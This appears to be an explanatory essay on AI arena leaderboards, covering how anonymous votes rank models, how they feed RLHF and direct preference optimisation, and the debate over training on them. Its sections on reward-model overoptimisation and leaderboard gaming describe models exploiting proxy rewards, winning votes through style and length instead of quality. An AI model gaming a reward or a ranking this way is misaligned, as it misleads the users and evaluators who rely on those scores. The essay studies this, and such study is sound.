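# Anonymous crowd votes on AI answers as a training target and as an evaluation signal

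## How anonymous votes rank models and how they reach training

An AI arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote which. A visitor types a question or a task, reads two answers and votes for the better one. The operators combine the votes into a ranking of the models. The largest of these sites began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and has been called Arena since 28 January 2026.

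Developers can use the votes as an evaluation signal, to measure models that the votes had no part in shaping, or as a training target, by training or selecting models to win more votes. LMArena, which runs the site, welcomed the training use in June 2025, calling it a positive thing when testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited records of about two million comparisons and concluded that developers risk fitting their models to the arena instead of making them better in general.

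### From prompt to reveal

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. It starts when a visitor enters a prompt in Battle mode. Arena draws two models from its pool, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without names. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the visitor can send follow-up questions to the same pair. The visitor then picks one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, and neither do votes from the separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

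The models with codenames in the pool are unreleased versions that developers want to test on the public. The rules of 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least 20% of battles to match two public models.

Voters are unpaid and are not asked for credentials. Arena describes them as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They judge answers to their own prompts, so a programmer may well know whether the code works, but someone asking about an unfamiliar illness may be unable to tell which answer is right. They don't have to explain their choices.

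Voters accept Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, which forbids bad-faith votes and payment for votes. It also gives the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence over whatever visitors type, and allows outside AI providers to use that material to improve their technology. Under Arena's *Privacy Policy*, the company may pass prompts and votes to the developers of the models on the site, who may use them to evaluate, improve and develop their products. So, at least on paper, voters agree to the use of their prompts and votes in training.

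### From votes to a score

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of every contestant from pairwise results. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, both positive numbers, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Arena estimates each model's strength by finding the values that make the full record of votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two out of three battles. Two models can be compared without ever meeting, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

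To publish the result, Arena takes the logarithm of each strength and stretches it to a familiar scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If D is A's score minus B's, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Score gap | Expected win rate of the higher-ranked model |
| --- | --- |
| 13 points | 51.9% |
| 27 points | 53.9% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
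| 400 points | 90.9% |

Small gaps separate the models at the top. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (IT之家), printed Arena's text ranking for the first week of September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth with 1494. With a 13-point lead, Claude Fable 5 should win about 52 of 100 battles against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, in 22nd place with 1480 points, should still win 46 of 100 against the leader.

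The measurement is itself uncertain by a similar amount. Claude Fable 5 had a margin of 5 points either way after 27,189 votes, and the newly listed Gemini model had a margin of 9 after 5,125, so the two ranges just overlap. IT Home tells its readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties. But a ranked list invites people to read it as a ranked list, and a developer who finds some trait that wins two more battles in every hundred can climb from eighth place to first. The trait might be better reasoning, or it might be a friendlier tone. (Arena adjusts its scores for some style features, which narrows the second possibility without closing it.)

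The formula also gives each model a single strength score for all kinds of prompts. If A is better at code and B is better at Russian, their order depends on how many visitors ask about code and how many write in Russian. That mix changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model could have risen in the ranking over that period without changing.

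### How preferences become training

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model answers people. They can use votes at several points in this process.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable, token by token. This does not directly teach the model which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

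For that, developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer as input and returns a single number, r. The training data consist of comparisons in which a person preferred one answer to another. For each comparison the developer minimises

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, winner) − r(prompt, loser) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again. Put e^r in place of a model's strength, and a / (a + b) turns into σ of the difference between two rewards. Arena's ranking assigns one number to each model. A reward model assigns a number to each answer, including answers that no voter has ever seen, and this is what makes it useful for training.

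The loss depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, so the model learns which answer is better but not whether either is good. This affects "both bad" votes most. If the developer treats them as ties, two useless answers have the same effect on training as two excellent ones. If the developer discards ties, the information that both answers were bad is lost.

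With a reward model in hand, the developer can apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward models are reliable only for answers that resemble their training data, so developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and p₀(y|x) for the same probability before this stage. The model then maximises the average of

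r(x, y) − λ · log[ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure, from human comparisons to the adjusted model, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The expression above has a known best solution, in which p(y|x) is proportional to p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ). Solve that for r and the reward becomes λ · log[ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves

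loss = −log σ( λ · log[ p(winner|x) / p₀(winner|x) ] − λ · log[ p(loser|x) / p₀(loser|x) ] )

The developer can train the model directly on the comparisons, which makes it more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other.

A battle already contains a prompt, two answers and a choice, so both methods can use it with almost no editing. The same votes, under the same statistical model, can produce either a leaderboard for ranking models or a reward for training them.

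### Four routes from the arena to a model

The most basic route from Arena to training uses visitors' prompts without their votes. Many developers run their models on their own servers, and Arena sends prompts to them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. These developers can see every prompt Arena sends to their models, but not the rival model's answer or the visitor's vote. They can commission good answers to the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, use the prompts as practice material in reinforcement learning, or shift the balance of their other training data towards the subjects and languages that Arena visitors favour.

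There is some dispute over how much one month's prompts help a developer prepare for the next month's. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. They found that 7.3% of December's prompts came back word for word in January, or 9% if close paraphrases were included. In its June 2025 post, LMArena replied in effect that around 70% of each month's prompts are new and that no model can be prepared for them. Both claims can be true, because a developer who cannot memorise the prompts in advance can still learn a great deal about what kind of prompts to expect.

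Developers can also train models on the votes themselves. They can take battles from a public release, or battles that Arena has shared privately, and use them to train a reward model or to run direct preference optimisation. The model then learns from the voters' choices, whether those were informed or careless.

Developers can also test several finished versions of a model on Arena under codenames and release the one voters liked best. The votes then determine which version the public gets, without changing any version's weights. Arena permits this and advertises it to visitors as a way to influence which models move forward. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of many tends to overstate how good the winning version is.

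The last route uses AI models to imitate the voters. A developer can take a small sample of arena prompts and have a strong model generate thousands more like them, with answers, or have an AI judge choose between answers as a voter would and train on its choices. Arena's team helped make such judges credible. In 2023 it published 3,300 comparisons by expert annotators, mostly graduate students, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. The team later built ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, on which an AI judge's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the ranking by human votes, according to Singh and colleagues. This correlation measures agreement on the order of models, so the judge may still disagree with the voter in any given battle.

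These routes differ in how much they tell the developer about voters. The developer learns what people ask through an API and what they prefer through a reward model. Variant testing gives a single score per candidate. An AI judge conveys voters' preferences indirectly and adds its own biases.

### What Arena shares, and with whom

The first public release contained 33,000 conversations with votes, collected from more than 13,000 users between April and June 2023. Arena's team listed RLHF as a possible use and said such data were scarce, citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2. The team also warned against training chatbots on the data without filtering, because it included offensive conversations. A later release contained about 100,000 battles.

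The next release, known as the 140K dataset, covers April to July 2025. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts 135,634 judgments of 53 models in it. Voters chose the first answer in 35.8% of battles and the second in 36.7%, and the other 27.5% were ties or "both bad". About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still named a winner in 79% of those battles. A reward model trained on the raw file will learn from these votes too.

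Under the original policy of May 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site with Berkeley colleagues, would periodically publish 20% of its vote data (LMSYS, 2024). Developers could ask for early access to the part involving their own models. A developer testing an unreleased model could receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. The group held back the rest to reduce the risk that developers would overfit to the arena.

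The limit loosened in stages. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed the organisers to publishing, from 1 July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard but only some of the prompts and answers. It kept the 20% limit for unreleased models. The April 2026 rules contain no percentage, and Arena now commits to sharing conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve those models.

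Even at its strictest, the 20% rule limited only the data Arena shared, not what developers collected through their own APIs. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer with its own API could collect every prompt sent to its models, while one whose model ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public releases or apply for its 20%. The rule, which was meant to prevent overfitting, restricted smaller developers the most.

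To estimate the resulting imbalance, Singh and colleagues added up the battles that each company's models had played:

| Recipient | Estimated share of arena data |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download; developers of fully open-source models also disclose more about how they made them. Part of the gap arises because some companies put more models on the site, and part because Arena chooses to show some models more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the peak for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

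The estimates count opportunities to collect data, but a company may have discarded what it received. Each prompt also goes to two models, so two companies can hold the same prompt. Cohere competes with the companies at the top of the table, and the paper acknowledges this conflict of interest by listing the models its authors had submitted. A difference this large remains despite these caveats.

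### The business of votes

In September 2025, LMArena began selling what it learns from voters to AI developers and other businesses through a service called AI Evaluations. Customers receive detailed analyses of how their models fare with the public and representative samples of the feedback. At the launch, LMArena promised to apply the same method to every model and to keep the public leaderboard free of commercial influence.

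In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the site had annualised revenue of $100 million, totals of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and over 10 million visitors a month. The revenue depends on how much customers consume and does not recur automatically, according to Constantin (2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*).

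Arena ranks models and also sells their makers advice on improving them, so it has an interest in both. Even if Arena keeps its promise of neutrality, the service gives developers another reason to try to win more votes, and better information for doing so.

### Where training use is on record

Developers' access to arena data is easy to show, but their use of it is harder to establish because they disclose little about their post-training data. In one clear case, Google stated in its 2024 technical report on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models, that it used the prompts, but not the answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This public dataset contains a million conversations from 2023, which LMSYS gathered from the arena and from a demonstration page for its chatbot Vicuna. The dataset contains no votes, so we know that Google trained on what visitors asked, but not whether it also used their preferences.

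In another case, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned small models on arena data in an experiment to measure the effect. Arena has apparently used votes to train a product of its own. According to Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, it used more than five million votes to train Max, a router that picks a model for each incoming request but does not write the answer.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The case is often cited, but it doesn't establish that Meta trained on arena votes, because Meta could have optimized the model with those votes, with paid raters or with a reward model trained on either.

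It is an inference that the companies receiving the most arena data train on it. LMArena told its users in June 2025 that their preferences had already changed how models are trained, but did not name a model. Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers are actively exploiting their arena data, given how much a high rank is worth. That seems a reasonable guess, since these companies have both the data and the motive, but the audit could only observe what data they received, not how they used it.

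## The case for training on crowd votes

Much of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as writing an email or a short story, has no correct answer. Wei-Lin Chiang, who co-founded Arena with Angelopoulos, gave the email example in a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *In the Arena*. He said people struggle to give a draft an absolute rating but find it easier to say which of two drafts is better. Arena's founders used these comparisons to measure models, and the same reasoning supports training on them. If the preference of the person who wanted the email is the best evidence of which draft is better, a developer who wants a model to write better emails has good reason to train on that preference.

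Arena's organisers have never sharply separated using votes for training from using them for evaluation. LMSYS (2024) described its releases of votes and prompts as "supporting research and model improvement". In Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Angelopoulos said that Arena emphasises real users' tasks "so that people know what to target". Because Arena scores every task by vote, targeting users' tasks is much the same as targeting their votes.

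### Preference as an aim

In *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 conference presentation, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The idea is that developers can separately test how well a model knows chemistry, writes grammatically and follows instructions, but users care about the whole answer. Angelopoulos argued similarly in the 2024 interview that a fixed test can show that a model knows historical facts, but people want more from an answer than any list of tests will cover.

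To train a model, a developer needs a number to maximise, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a substitute for that formula, and as so rich a source that it is hard to replace. His 2026 talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, uses backflips as an example. Most people can pick the better of two, but few could write a rule for scoring them.

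This argument is weaker where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, because developers can reward correctness directly. Angelopoulos agreed that pairwise preference is not the only signal worth having for less subjective tasks. The argument still applies to advice, explanation, drafting, tone and much else. When OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o in 2025, its list of improvements, reproduced by Willison, included better "intuition and creativity" and "fewer emojis". It is hard to see how anyone would establish such progress without asking people.

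An obvious objection is that people have biases, such as a liking for long answers. Angelopoulos accepted this but said it was unclear whether the biases were good or bad, and that Arena tried to describe them without judging them. The interviewer asked why the ranking that adjusts for style was not yet the default, and Angelopoulos replied that making it the default would impose Arena's opinion on the community. The interviewer answered that having no opinion is also an opinion. The choice matters more for training than for ranking, because Arena can publish scores both with and without the adjustment and let readers choose, while a developer has to settle on one reward. A developer who trains on raw votes accepts whatever influence length and headings have on voters.

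People who accept preference as the aim can also disagree about whose preference to use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that Willison quoted in May 2025 that tests like Arena's are often skewed towards uses that ordinary people don't have. He said Meta would instead go by what users of its own products said they wanted and by their "revealed preferences", meaning what their behaviour shows they want. Angelopoulos had already conceded part of this in 2024, saying, "We represent the people that come and vote."

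### The person who asked

Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which gives them one advantage over most paid annotators. Someone who asks for a quiet place to stay in Lisbon knows their budget and whether by "quiet" they mean a side street or a village, but an annotator has to guess.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a section of the site for models that search the web. Between March and May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. They write that only the original user knows the "hidden intent" behind a prompt, so they treat the winning answer as the one that suited that user better and do not claim that it is objectively correct.

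Their data also show that most prompts leave room for such judgments. Only 19.3% were simple factual lookups, even though the service was built for searching. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis, guidance or a synthesis of several sources. The asker has a real advantage in judging whether an answer suits their purpose and taste, but a much smaller one in judging its accuracy. A recommendation can rest on false facts, and knowing what you wanted does not tell you whether a cited page supports the claim beside it.

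### Prompts nobody can memorise

A developer can raise a model's score on a fixed test by training on the answers. Crowd votes are harder to game this way because users keep asking new questions. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt on earlier days. The duplicates were mostly greetings.

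For the defenders of training, this turns a vice into a virtue. A model trained on March's votes faces April's questions, so it can gain only by learning something that carries over to new prompts. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* went further in 2025, stating that any non-trivial rise in Arena score "has to come from substantial model improvements". (The statement was part of a dispute about testing several variants of a model.)

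The freshness figures support the claim about memorising, but not the stronger claim. New prompts from the same site still come from much the same visitors, with the same tastes. A model that learned in March to open with a compliment could still win votes that way in April, on questions it had never seen. Whether that counts as a substantial improvement depends on whether "improvement" means winning votes, which is the point in dispute.

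The blog post *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* accepts this and recommends training on the votes anyway. It argues that training for a test becomes unfair only when some developers can do much more of it than others, so Arena should release all its data and let everyone train. A high score would then mean that Arena's community likes the model, and readers could decide how much that matters to them. This proposal answers the complaint about unequal access well, but it gives up the idea that the score measures anything beyond what the community likes. Arena's customers may be less willing to give that up.

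### The price of a preference

Preference data are expensive to buy. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a 2023 newsletter post, estimated that the data for Llama 2 cost $8 million, a figure Arena's team cited when it released its first votes. The author had first estimated about $20 million, then noticed an error in counting conversations with several turns. The same post estimated the whole project at $20 million to $45 million, so preference data would have taken roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the budget.

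By then Arena had gathered around 53,000 unpaid votes in three months, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, while no one outside Meta had access to Meta's comparisons. A university group or a small company may have to choose between free votes and no human preferences.

Visitors come to Arena for free access to the models. Angelopoulos said in December 2025 that Arena pays for all the answers, at ordinary enterprise discounts, and that this was the main use of the $100 million it had raised by then. A developer who downloads a public release of the votes pays none of this. But the votes are not a perfect substitute for paid annotation, because a developer can instruct paid annotators to check the facts before choosing and can't require this of Arena's visitors.

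### Nine reward models put to the vote

The argument so far assumes that training on preferences produces models people prefer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on the arena in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They mainly wanted to build Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that predicts how useful a reward model will be before anyone spends money on training with it. To check the predictions, they trained some models and let visitors vote on them.

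The researchers took nine existing reward models and one small language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from arena battles and the rest from two tests of knowledge and mathematics. Every reward model then scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one from a randomly drawn place in its ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers used the same random draws for all nine reward models and trained a separate copy of the language model on each set of pairs by direct preference optimisation. The nine copies therefore differed only in which reward model's scores were used to select their training pairs.

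For six days in September 2024, visitors compared the models' outputs without knowing which model was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The paper's text gives 13 as the number of competing models, but its results include only 12: the nine tuned copies and three models the researchers left unchanged. The reported average of 2,032 battles per model also fits 12, since each vote involves two models.

| Model in the test | Arena score | Score adjusted for style |
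| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged | 1228 | 1229 |
| Tuned with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1209 |
| Tuned with Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1203 |
| Tuned with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1201 |
| Tuned with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1197 |
| Tuned with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1185 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged (starting point)** | **1178** | **1177** |
| Tuned with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1171 |
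| Tuned with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1170 |
| Tuned with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1170 |
| Tuned with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1170 |
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 1152 | 1152 |

The best copy gained 38 points, enough to win about 55 of 100 battles against its starting point. That closed three-quarters of the gap with a model almost nine times its size. Adjusting for length and formatting reduced the gain only to 32 points, so longer answers and extra headings explain little of it. Five of the nine copies finished above the starting point, four of them by more than the margins of error. The other four finished slightly below it, including the one tuned with the largest reward model. Training on predicted preferences can win a model more votes, but it doesn't help when the predictor is poor.

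A reward model's accuracy on single battles, meaning how often it picked the same answer as the voter, best predicted its usefulness. How well it ranked whole models predicted almost nothing. This makes sense because training uses one comparison at a time, and errors that cancel out in a ranking still end up in the training pairs. A reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts also predicted usefulness better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any weak spot in its reward.

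Overall, the benchmark's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the vote scores. With only nine tuned models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.95. The paper also has a conflict of interest, because its authors include Arena's founders and several people who had helped make the Athene models that came first. Blind voting protects the scores from this conflict, but it could still have affected the choice of what to test.

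Reward models that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, especially in mathematics, tended to produce copies that voters liked more, even after the adjustment for style. Voters therefore seem to favour something connected with being correct, which gives some support to training on their votes. But a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just favours the longer answer, matched voters' choices 59.8% of the time in one comparison, slightly more often than the Nemotron reward model. On questions with checkable answers, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time, worse than chance.

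Frick and colleagues tested the reward models for correctness, but they reported only vote results for the nine tuned copies, so the copy that gained 38 points may have become better or worse at mathematics, or stayed the same. They also did not train any of the nine reward models on arena votes for the experiment. The experiment therefore supports training on good predictions of preference more directly than training on the raw votes.

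### Battles without voters

*Arena Learning*, a 2024 Microsoft project by Luo, Sun and colleagues, replaced the arena's human voters with an AI judge. The researchers complained that human battles were slow and expensive, and that outsiders could get at most 10% of the conversations. In their version, a model called WizardLM-β and several leading models answer a large collection of prompts, and the judge picks the winners. The results become training data for the next version of WizardLM-β, which then competes again.

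The researchers ran three rounds of training with 90,000 examples in each. On WizardArena, their own simulated leaderboard, the smaller version of the model rose from 871 points to 1274, gaining 343 points in the first round, 32 in the second and 28 in the third. A larger version's win rate against GPT-4o in simulated battles rose from 8% to 34%. Scores also rose on three other chatbot tests, but AI models judge those too.

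Luo and colleagues defend the substitution by showing that WizardArena ranks models much as the human arena does, with an average consistency of 98.79% across several measures. This is strong evidence that the judge can rank existing models, but weaker evidence about WizardLM-β, which was trained for three rounds on an AI judge's choices and may have picked up habits that the judge scores more highly than people would. The large first gain could also come from training on stronger models' answers, which would help even without a contest. A blind test with human voters, like the one Frick and colleagues ran, could have shown how much of the 403-point gain people would notice.

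## The case against training on crowd votes

Some opponents of training on crowd votes would keep the votes as an evaluation signal and object only when developers optimise for them. Others think voters are too careless for their votes to serve either purpose.

The camp that holds the milder position argues that votes may be a decent guide to quality among models that nobody tuned to win them, but a much worse guide once developers start tuning. This is its answer to why the position can look inconsistent, since if votes show which model is better, training a model to win them should improve it.

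### Quality plus style

A little algebra makes this precise. Let a model's vote score V be the sum of its quality Q and its style appeal S, meaning whatever it gains from tone, length and layout:

V = Q + S

Suppose that Q and S vary independently from one model to the next, with standard deviations σQ and σS. The correlation between V and Q is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because S is independent of Q, it adds nothing to the covariance, which is σQ². It does add to the variance of V, which is σQ² + σS². So

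corr(V, Q) = σQ² / (σQ · √(σQ² + σS²)) = σQ / √(σQ² + σS²)

If both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and someone who picks a model by its votes will do fairly well. If developers then notice that style wins votes and compete on it until σS reaches 2, the correlation falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though voters judge answers the same way as before.

The algebra treats style (S) as worthless, which Arena's founders would dispute, since a clear layout may be part of what a user wants. The correlation also depends on how much style varies between models, not on its average level. If every developer added the same amount of bold text, no model would gain on another and the correlation would stay at 0.71. It falls only when some developers pursue style harder than others. If the spread of quality doubled along with the spread of style, the correlation would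 return to 0.71.

The most important assumption is that quality and style are independent. They could be positively correlated if well-funded developers lead on both, or negatively correlated if work on style takes time from work on quality.

| Correlation between Q and S | V and Q, equal spreads | V and Q, style spread doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

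The correlation falls in every row. A drop from 0.87 to 0.76 is a minor problem, but a drop to zero would make the ranking useless as a guide to quality.

Shrinking differences in quality lower the correlation just as growing differences in style do. If σQ halves and σS stays the same, the correlation again falls to 0.45. This could matter at the top of the leaderboard. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled developers as rivals who invest in several abilities to raise their win rates, then looked at data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. The leading models had moved closer together over time. Developers still kept distinct strengths in different categories of task, but improved most in the categories where they lagged. This is evidence against the idea that competition for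 votes is only a contest in formatting. But Arena's category scores also come from votes, so they can't show how much of a developer's lead in any category is due to style.

The principle behind the algebra is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar general version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Singh and colleagues open their audit of Arena by quoting Goodhart's original sentence. Here the regularity is the correlation of 0.71, and competition on style breaks it.

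### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a form of Goodhart's law in language models at OpenAI. Because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

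They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With both methods, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is the average of log[ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ], the same quantity that λ penalises in reinforcement learning. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score follows

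best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α governs the early gains, and β governs how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the over-optimisation. The λ penalty helped only in the way that stopping early would.

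The sum V = Q + S does not by itself imply that Q will fall. If Q and S are independent and normally distributed, a model that scores one point above average on V is, on average, σQ²/(σQ² + σS²) points above average on Q. This is half a point when the spreads are equal and a fifth of a point when the spread of S is twice that of Q, but it is always positive. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that simple noise in a reward makes the gains from optimisation smaller than expected but does not make optimisation harmful. They attribute the actual decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

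A reward model trained on arena data can diverge from voters' preferences, and those preferences can diverge from answer quality. The 2022 experiment covers only the first gap, as the researchers acknowledge. New votes would reveal that gap, because an over-optimised model would start losing battles, but they would not reveal growth in S, which wins battles.

This limits what supporters of training can claim for Arena's constant supply of new prompts and votes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on new feedback, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so returns diminish. The new feedback also does not reduce the shortfall caused by simple noise.

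Later experiments extended the result to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits this method, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

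Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data would help, using 1,000 prompts from Arena's 140K dataset and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the voters. They trained small proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons it labelled, then used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in M across the experiment raised √(log M) by about 40%, and going from 300,000 comparisons to Arena's 82 million votes would raise it by only another 20%. The pattern held when random errors reversed a third of the labels. These results suggest that having more votes lets a developer safely optimise only slightly harder.

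Over-optimisation does not always follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The damage depends on whether a reward's errors favour the answers that optimisation selects.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a case where training on a proxy reward made a legal reasoning model less accurate. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and it corrected only 4. Its answers grew by about 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. The training used no crowd votes, and the correlation between the proxy and accuracy stayed near zero throughout. Crowd votes would have to be a much worse proxy than most of their critics think to cause a drop this large.

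### Votes as a gauge

Singh and colleagues propose reforming Arena. They ask the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased variants, and to cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. They also want the organisers to retire proprietary and open models at equal rates, disclose which models were retired, and choose models for battles so that uncertainty falls fastest.

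These reforms would make access to the data more equal and selective reporting harder, but they would still allow training on votes. Reserving votes for evaluation would be a stricter rule, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it. A developer who can see the leaderboard can optimize for it without any vote data, for instance by paying annotators whose tastes are similar to the voters'. Arena could withhold more prompts and votes, but then outside researchers would lose them too.

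### Rejecting the votes altogether

Surge AI, a company that sells expert annotation to AI developers, thinks crowd votes fail even as a way to evaluate answers. It describes unpaid voters who skim two answers for two seconds and click on their favourite. Nobody checks their choices or removes voters who repeatedly reward invented facts. According to Surge, the easiest ways to climb the ranking are therefore to write longer answers and add headings, bullet points and emoji. It cites the experimental Llama 4 as the result.

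Surge gives two examples of voters choosing the wrong answer. In one, they preferred an answer that misplaced a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz* over one that placed it correctly. In the other, they preferred an answer that listed a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

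To show that such cases are common, Surge reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It does not explain how it chose the votes, what instructions its reviewers had, or how often two reviewers agreed. Without that agreement rate, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from bad voting and how much from differences in taste.

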